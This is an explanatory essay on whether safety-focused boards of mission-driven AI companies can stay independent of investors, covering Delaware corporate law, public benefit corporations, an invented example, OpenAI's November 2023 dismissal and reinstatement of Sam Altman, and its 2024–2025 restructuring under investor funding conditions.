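# Can a mission-driven AI company with outside investors keep its safety-focused board independent?

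## How boards answer to investors, and what a safety mission changes

A mission-driven AI company is a business whose founding documents commit it to a public good, usually the safe development of artificial intelligence, as well as to profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main examples. Large AI models are expensive to train and run, and both companies have raised the money from investors who expect a return. Both also have unusual legal structures meant to let the board reject a profitable step, such as releasing a new model, if it would harm the mission. Whether a board can refuse and make the refusal last depends partly on company law and partly on how much the company and its investors need each other.

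### What a board does and who chooses it

A board of directors legally directs a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves daily operations to managers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board normally acts by majority vote, so four votes decide a question on a full board of seven.

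Shareholders elect the directors. By default, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter provides for a yearly election with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. A majority can usually also remove a director without giving a reason. So shareholders in an ordinary company can replace a board that turns down profit, and the directors know this before they make a decision.

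A company's charter (formally its certificate of incorporation) can separate voting power from ownership. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue several classes of shares and give each class full votes, limited votes or none, whatever its claim on the profits. Fox Corporation, for example, has one class with a vote per share and another with almost no votes, according to a ruling published by the Delaware Courts. Founders like such arrangements because they can sell most of the shares and keep control. A company can also protect a mission this way, by creating a class of shares with votes but almost no financial stake. If the charter entitles that class to elect four directors out of seven, only its holders can remove those four without cause. A mission guardian, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a body that holds this kind of power over a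 for-profit company in order to protect its mission, and has no claim on the profits.

### To whom directors owe their duties

Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty of loyalty and care. Organisations differ in whom, or what, the director owes it to.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end, as *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarises the case law. A cautious board still has room to act, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision that directors took with care and without a conflict of interest. The board could delay a risky product, for example, and plausibly argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more than the delay.

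Directors lose this discretion when control of the company is up for sale. Under the *Revlon* ruling of 1986, they must then pursue the highest value reasonably available to shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026. He said Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

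A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, so they wrong nobody by turning down revenue for the sake of those purposes. But these duties are hard to enforce. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue, and in Delaware donors cannot. If the whole board drifts from the charity's purposes, that typically leaves only the attorney general to sue.

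Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, in 2013. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Under its generous safe harbour, directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

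Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need shares worth $10 billion, but only $2 million if the company were listed. People whom the product might hurt cannot sue on this ground, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Shareholders will seldom sue over too much profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes that point about Anthropic's trustees, whom some shareholders may also sue, and it applies equally to directors.

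In July 2026 a Delaware court issued the state's first written ruling on what PBC directors owe in a sale of control. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned a student lender called MPower Financing. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and about to breach its loan terms. Two existing lenders offered new money on terms that would raise their share of the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of them already had two designees on the board (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026), so the board handed the negotiation to a committee of independent directors. Other shareholders sued the committee for not searching hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors have no *Revlon* duty to pursue only the highest price and that the safe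 harbour covered the committee.

The ruling lets a safety-focused board turn down the highest bidder for the mission's sake with much less fear of a lawsuit. But the same deference would protect a board that informed itself about the mission, weighed it, and accepted the highest bid anyway. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained only about price, so the court did not have to decide what happens when directors neglect the public benefit.

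PBC status is not hard to drop either. The PBC subchapter sets no special vote for this, so the ordinary rule for changing a charter applies. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter requires a board resolution, then approval by a majority of the voting shares and by a separate majority of any class whose special rights the change would harm.

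### Who counts as independent

An outside director is one who is not an employee or manager of the company. To be formally independent, the director must also have no ties that are disqualifying under a legal or stock exchange test.

Under Nasdaq Listing Rule 5605, a director counts as independent only if the board finds that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule automatically disqualifies some directors, including anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from board fees. It also disqualifies a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of a business that trades with the company, if the payments exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Owning shares in the company does not by itself disqualify a director.

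Delaware's test applies to one transaction at a time. A director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who does. "Material" means likely to impair the director's objectivity. Amendments in 2025 linked this test to the stock exchange's. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, Delaware courts presume that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported.

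A good deal gets past both tests. Friendship is not on Nasdaq's list, so it counts only if the board, which may include the friends, thinks it matters. In Delaware it could qualify as an "other relationship", but the challenger has to prove it in detail. Gratitude fares worse: under the Delaware Code, the fact that an interested party nominated a director is not, of itself, evidence against that director. Yet people remember who gave them a job. (This can help a mission as well as hurt it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on Anthropic's directors, who "won't easily forget those who nominated them".)

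The independence test can miss large customer and supplier ties because its threshold scales with the size of the business. An executive of a cloud provider with $300 billion in annual revenue could sit on an AI company's board while that company paid the provider up to $15 billion a year, and still pass the 5% test. A director whose wealth depends on a launch may also vote on it, because under the Delaware Code, a PBC director's stake in the company does not alone create a conflict when the board balances profit against mission, unless it would also be a conflict in an ordinary company.

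Shared outlook is the hardest to test for because it involves no tie. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press about Silicon Valley "echo chambers" in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and might not think to ask awkward questions. A board full of such people could pass every formal test of independence and still never refuse anything.

A safety mission needs a board with effective independence, meaning that it is able and willing to refuse a profitable step and to make the refusal last. This is only loosely related to formal independence. An employee on the board fails Nasdaq's independence test but might still be the one who votes against a release.

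### How commercial pressure reaches a board

Commercial pressure is any push toward revenue or a higher valuation, whoever it comes from. The obvious ways for an investor to apply it are to bargain for a board seat or use its shares to elect and remove directors. Funding terms can create as much pressure without a vote. MPower's board had to act because its loans required a minimum amount of cash, and the remedy gave its lenders most of the company. An AI company that must raise money every year or so is almost always in a milder version of that position.

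Computing contracts matter because the companies with the most computing power to sell are often investors too. An investor partner (an investor that also supplies the company with computing power, sells its products or buys them) can pressure the board without holding a seat. Staff can also exert pressure, because employees who hold shares lose money when a release is delayed, and the best of them can leave for a rival. Competition creates pressure even if no one applies it deliberately. Kreps wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as rivals with looser ones gained ground.

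Most efforts to protect a company's mission have focused on pressure from shareholders. The reasoning comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined "amoral drift" for the way companies abandon social commitments over time. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by behaving worse. Each small shareholder knows that a single vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and sells. Boards expect such bids and behave worse first to keep control. The natural remedy is to shield the board from shareholders, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic set out to do.

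*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shielding an AI company's board from shareholder votes guards against the wrong threat. It sees the danger in "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, because the shield does nothing to stop engineers from resigning or a supplier from siding with them. The argument relies heavily on one episode, at OpenAI in 2023, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it will. But such pressure is plausible wherever talent and chips are scarce.

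### An invented example

Larkfield AI, an invented company, is a public benefit corporation with seven directors. A mission guardian elects four of them, and the ordinary shareholders, who are investors and staff, elect three. The charter also has an override that ends the guardian's right to elect directors if 75% of the ordinary shares vote for it.

The override has to be drafted specially because the default law gives the guardian more protection. A charter amendment normally starts with a board resolution, which the guardian's four directors could decline to pass. If they did pass it, the guardian's class would still get a separate vote. But the Delaware Code lets a company make a class's voting powers depend on outside events, including another group's decision. Larkfield's lawyers used that permission, and in substance the ordinary shareholders can amend the charter alone. Real companies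 have made similar choices. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's arrangement, described a shareholder supermajority that could change it without the trustees' consent.

In mid-March Larkfield has a new model ready. The safety staff want three more months of tests, and the delay would cost about $2 billion in sales. The board votes four to three to wait, so the guardian's directors prevail that day. The chief executive must hold the release or risk dismissal. If an investor sued, the safe harbour would protect the four directors who voted to wait, because they had informed themselves and had nothing to gain.

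In April the largest investors and many employees gather 78% of the ordinary shares and trigger the override, which lets them elect the whole board. They replace the four directors. The law had protected the four from damages throughout, but the threat they faced was removal. The new board releases the model at the start of May, about six weeks after the refusal began.

Without the override, the delay would be legally binding, but investors could still decline to fund the next round, and the four mission-appointed directors would have to work out how long Larkfield could last without that money. Suppose instead that the override stays, and one of the four, an old friend of the chief executive, sees no point in a fight the board would lose anyway. The March vote would then go four to three for release, and nobody would need the override. An outsider would see a board with a mission-appointed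 majority approve a product, but could not tell whether the deciding director had judged the model safe or had given in.

### Four questions for every company

The same four questions apply to each company and each dispute:

1. Who appoints and removes the directors? The answer has to cover removal as well as appointment, and any event that would shift either power to someone else.
2. What must the directors weigh? Profit alone, a charitable purpose alone, or a balance that they strike for themselves.
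3. What do they know? Under the Delaware Code, directors may rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. A board's picture of a model's dangers may therefore come from the managers who want to release it, unless the directors have staff, advisers or rights to information of their own.
4. Who can undo a refusal? This includes anyone who can amend the charter or replace the board, and also anyone whose money, labour or computing power the company cannot do without.

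## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal had left the board. They agreed to leave, even though no shareholder had the votes to remove them and no court had ordered them to reverse the dismissal. Court documents and sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 show fairly well how this happened, but people still disagree about why.

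### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board governed both. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to earn the investors a return. The outside directors also held no shares in the business, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of Altman's dismissal.

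The for-profit capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. But the cap was high. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in 2019 that it was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a projected return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money, GeekWire reported from the trial. Until an investor reaches the cap, it wants more revenue sooner, like any other investor. The cap could therefore protect the mission only once OpenAI had become enormously profitable.

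Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019, agreed in 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and committed another $10 billion in January 2023. It had no board seat, but it could effectively veto mergers and changes to the company's structure. These needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft's share of the contributions was 85% in 2019. Nobody seems to have thought this veto covered the choice of chief executive.

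The need for investors' money was shaping OpenAI's plans well before the crisis. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI had to reach it to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort. Such pressure on managers can change what a company does without a board vote.

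### Six directors, of whom four were enough

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. (OpenAI wrote in its announcement that most of the board was independent. That was true of the four directors who remained after the dismissal. That morning it had been three out of six.)

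The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis all left during the year, and nobody filled their seats. The larger board was not fully independent either. Zilis had children with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left in 2018, and she stayed on as a director after disclosing this to Altman and Brockman in July 2022, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

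OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting. The board had six members, so this took four votes, and Altman's critics had exactly four. They would have needed a fifth if the board had had nine members.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. It wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true only after the three directors left. The board's ability to act against its chief executive therefore depended on personal friendships, which formal tests of independence barely cover, and on luck, since the three had left for their own reasons.

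The same bylaw could have worked in Altman's favour. Investors could not remove an outside director, but the other directors could, and half the board were OpenAI's own managers. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

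### The five days

On Thursday night the four directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday they told Altman he was dismissed, and they immediately announced it online. Murati had called Microsoft's leaders 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, and they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president.

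Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers resigned within hours. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday several investors, including Microsoft, were pressing for Altman's return, and the board had begun to discuss it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prepared an alternative in case those talks failed. At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Smith, whose lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new Microsoft subsidiary and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft calculated that it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's staff and match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them.

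The directors also considered a merger as a way out of the crisis. On Saturday or Sunday they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a deal in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly disputed this and says she did not initiate the call. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were. Microsoft's veto over mergers may well have been one.

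On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, staff threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of 700 employees signed. A later count was 745 of 770, and both counts exceed 95% of the staff. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Murati, whom the board had put in charge three days earlier, heads the list of signatories that Fan and Nguyen cite. Sutskever also signed, and publicly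 apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Many of these employees stood to make a large sum of money by selling their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the unredacted thread, in which Scott and Nadella turned down Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Altman then proposed former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers "too risky". Altman asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept the list anyway, and Nadella asked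 for Summers's phone number.

Nadella later testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but in practice Altman, whom it had dismissed, was checking its successors with OpenAI's biggest investor, and the three people he proposed that day were the ones OpenAI announced that night. Taylor became chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not rejoin the board. Meyer (2023) titled his article on the result *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

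### The law firm's review

Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct as part of the deal. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on its website in March 2024.

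According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors believed they were easing a management problem and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The dismissal was within their "broad discretion", but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

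That last phrase means less than it seems to, because hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. Boards usually ask whether they would be better off with someone else. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, described roughly the same test for a nonprofit, whose board may dismiss a chief executive if it concludes that he is not advancing the mission. The old board had reached something close to that conclusion, and WilmerHale did not find that it had acted in bad faith. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

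The summary also omits any finding on whether Altman had been candid with the board. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately stated the board's reasons, so the board did believe that he had not been. OpenAI never published a full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check which complaints the lawyers investigated or what they concluded about them.

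The committee's independence was also open to question. Altman had proposed both members for the board after talking to them, and Microsoft had reviewed them. Sutskever, who had reason to be suspicious, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was by then too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

Based on the review, the board endorsed Altman's rehiring and restored his board seat. It elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November text messages. The board also set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission, and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

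### What the directors knew, and how they prepared

At the 2026 trial, former directors explained what they had kept to themselves in 2023. In recorded testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: that he resisted oversight, that he lied, and that other senior leaders were complaining about him. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She thought OpenAI's structure could withstand pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed.

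The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-documented example of how little the directors were told. Toner and McCauley had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner testified that it didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology, though he accepted that he probably hadn't emailed them about the release. Both accounts can be true. Nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history. But a board can't block a release it learns about afterward, and this one changed OpenAI's business more than any other.

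In May 2024 Toner added that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Murati's testimony supports the general complaint, describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

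The directors' evidence came mostly from Murati, through Sutskever. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo by disappearing email, only to the three outside directors, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

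In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer exposed weaknesses in the memo's sourcing. The memo included a claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to other people named in the memo as witnesses, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Asked why, he said that it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said that the whole process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

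The directors had a real reason to move fast and tell nobody. If they had interviewed executives, Altman would have heard about it within the day and might have found a fourth vote to remove a director first. But secrecy left them with one main source, no witness who had agreed to speak in public, and no ally among the investors or senior managers. It also kept them from learning how the staff felt. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

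### Whether safety was the reason

The review found that the board did not dismiss the chief executive over concerns about safety or the pace of development, and none of the four directors has described the dismissal as an attempt to block a particular product. Many people assumed in November 2023 that the board had acted to stop something dangerous, and one press report linked the dismissal to a research result called Q*.

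There were other motives too. Two days after the dismissal, Scott told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at the company in October, so Sutskever may have written the memo partly out of personal grievance. But he had only one of the four votes, and his grievance wouldn't explain the other three.

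Still, "trust" and "safety" overlapped in one section of the memo, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that same month, and the DSB, the company's internal safety review body. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought the model had to go through DSB review. If this is right, the board's complaint about candour was partly about how the company handled safety. But it may be wrong. In 2025 Sutskever said that he had believed he knew whether the model had gone through the review, and whether Altman had been for or against it, but that he did not actually know either.

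Safety was probably an indirect reason for the dismissal. The directors expected to face bigger safety decisions soon (McCauley said "the stakes were going to get a lot higher") and had stopped believing what the chief executive told them. A board in that position can't judge any release, and the directors were trying to make sure they could meaningfully refuse one later. They had no profitable step to refuse at the time, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether a mission-protecting board can do so.

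### Why the dismissal did not last

On one account, the board lost because of money. Investors wanted Altman back, employees were waiting for the share sale, and Microsoft had $25 billion ready. That averages more than $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the actual amounts were surely very uneven. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives much the same explanation, emphasizing employees and suppliers.

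The timing complicates that account, because employees were already promising to resign before Nadella's public offer on Sunday night. The offer did not start the revolt, but it made leaving less risky. An employee who quit on Friday stood to lose their job and possibly their shares, whereas one who signed on Monday had been assured of a job at Microsoft. The letter mentions only positions, and it isn't clear how many signatories knew that Microsoft also meant to match their equity. No one has published figures on whether employees with more shares were more likely to sign, and with more than 95% signing there would be little difference to find. Sutskever, who held shares, testified that he was not concerned about losing them. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

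Another explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. Nadella called its handling "amateur city", and staff wrote in their letter that the directors lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". The directors had given the public only one sentence of explanation, without an example. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees about "an evil coup". An employee who got that call on Friday evening had nothing from the board to weigh against it.

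Better preparation would surely have helped the board, but it's less clear that it would have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, so she knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet within two days she was trying to rehire him. Sutskever had written the case down, and he too signed the employees' letter. If the two people who knew the full story best didn't keep supporting the board, publishing it might not have won over the other 700 who signed.

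Employees also acted out of loyalty to Altman. Scott's email describes them "expressing loyalty" to Altman and Brockman while threatening to quit, and Brockman and Pachocki left before anyone had offered them anything. But Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman, so the signatures alone don't show who signed out of loyalty and who signed out of fear.

Others signed for the sake of the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. But she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and she left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why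 none of his suggestions for the board had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

Campbell's reasoning may explain why the employees' motives matter less than they seem to. Once an employee expected most colleagues to leave, staying meant working for an empty company with worthless shares and no research to do, so someone who loved Altman, someone waiting to sell shares and someone worried about safety all had the same reason to sign. Scattered threats to leave turned into that expectation because everyone had a place to go together, which only a company with Microsoft's money and computers could offer within a weekend. The board's poor preparation made its defeat quick, but Microsoft's offer better explains why it lost at all, because a well-prepared board would have faced the same offer.

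This conclusion is uncertain because the board might have prevented the rush if it had warned Microsoft, lined up a respected successor and given staff a credible explanation on the first afternoon. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that he feared losing them to a competitor, so he might have accepted a new chief executive whom the staff would follow.

### The power to dismiss and the power to make it last

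The legal power to dismiss Altman worked as designed. Four directors voted to remove him, and he lost the job at noon. Investors could not appeal, and they had no override like the one in the Larkfield example. The board was about as well protected as a board can be by the usual legal measures: who could remove the directors, whom they owed duties to, and whether they had shares.

None of that gave the board researchers, computers or money. It controlled the nonprofit, and through it a company whose value lay almost entirely in people who could leave. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. The directors could keep their seats for as long as they liked, but they might soon have been governing a company with few staff.

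That left the board the option of letting OpenAI collapse. According to Sutskever, when the executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would betray the mission, Toner replied to the effect that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Many employees took this as proof that the board had become irrational. Toner's reply was correct about a nonprofit director's duty, since directors may let a charity's business fail if it is doing harm. But if OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a decent argument for giving in. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed with Toner, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

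## OpenAI, 2024–2025: investors ask for a conventional company and two states set conditions

The crisis of November 2023 changed who sat on OpenAI's board, but a nonprofit still controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors still owed no fiduciary duty to investors. Within a year OpenAI was raising money from investors who wanted a more conventional company and had set a deadline for the change.

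### Funding that could turn into debt

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round that valued it at $157 billion. Thrive Capital, whose purchase of employees' shares had been in doubt after Altman's dismissal, led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. The investors would get shares only if OpenAI restructured within two years. If it didn't, they could ask for their money back, as Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported.

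OpenAI would then have had to repay the $6.6 billion plus 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. If that is a yearly rate, the total after two years would have been about $7.8 billion. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the reported conditions were that the nonprofit's board would lose control and keep only a minority shareholder's votes, and that the caps on investors' returns would end.

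None of this gave investors a vote, so they could not have removed the directors for keeping the old structure. But OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to CSET. It would have had to borrow the repayment or raise it from new investors, who would have seen how the previous ones fared. OpenAI's directors knew in advance roughly how much the company would owe if they refused, and when, whereas the four mission-appointed directors in the Larkfield example had to guess whether investors would fund the next round.

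Such a term also influences directors who don't care about investors. A nonprofit director's duty is to the mission, which an insolvent OpenAI could not pursue. A conscientious director could therefore vote for everything the investors wanted, believing it served the mission.

The threat of repayment probably weakened as OpenAI's value rose. By March 2025 SoftBank was investing at a valuation of $260 billion, which made a stake bought at $157 billion worth about two-thirds more. An investor would rather keep that stake than collect 9% a year, although the higher valuation assumed that OpenAI would restructure. heise online also reported that investors could negotiate for a larger block of shares instead of repayment, so missing the deadline might have forced OpenAI to give up more shares rather than made it insolvent.

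The SoftBank deal put more money at stake. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments: $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The second would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, so up to $20 billion depended on the restructuring. SoftBank's published condition was narrower than the one reported in 2024. It required OpenAI to recapitalise its "economic waterfall", the order in which investors, staff and the nonprofit share profits. The announcement contains no condition about who appoints the board.

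The nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI when it accepted both deals, so the board was partly responsible for the pressure. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had little choice. In their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), they told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

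### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would have had only a minority shareholder's powers.

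OpenAI said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also listed as a defect that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. That description was fair, but this restriction was the board's main legal protection. It allowed the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023 without considering the effect on the share price.

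Rose Chan Loui, who directs a programme on nonprofit law at UCLA, doubted that the new directors would bargain hard for the charity. She told Transformer that people generally regarded them as friendly to Altman. She also suspected that outsiders had invested so much that the nonprofit had already lost control in practice, and that the best it could hope for might be to "take the money and run".

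It was difficult to decide how much money the nonprofit should receive. Press reports put its planned stake at $30 billion to $37.5 billion. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the law also required compensation for the loss of control. Karen Blackistone, an investment firm's general counsel, thought the law did not require a separate payment for that. In February 2025 Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a pretext to disrupt the company's fundraising. It may have been, but it still suggested that $30 billion was too low.

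The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already examining the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round closed, and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. She had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such charities, in this case "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California had authority because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California.

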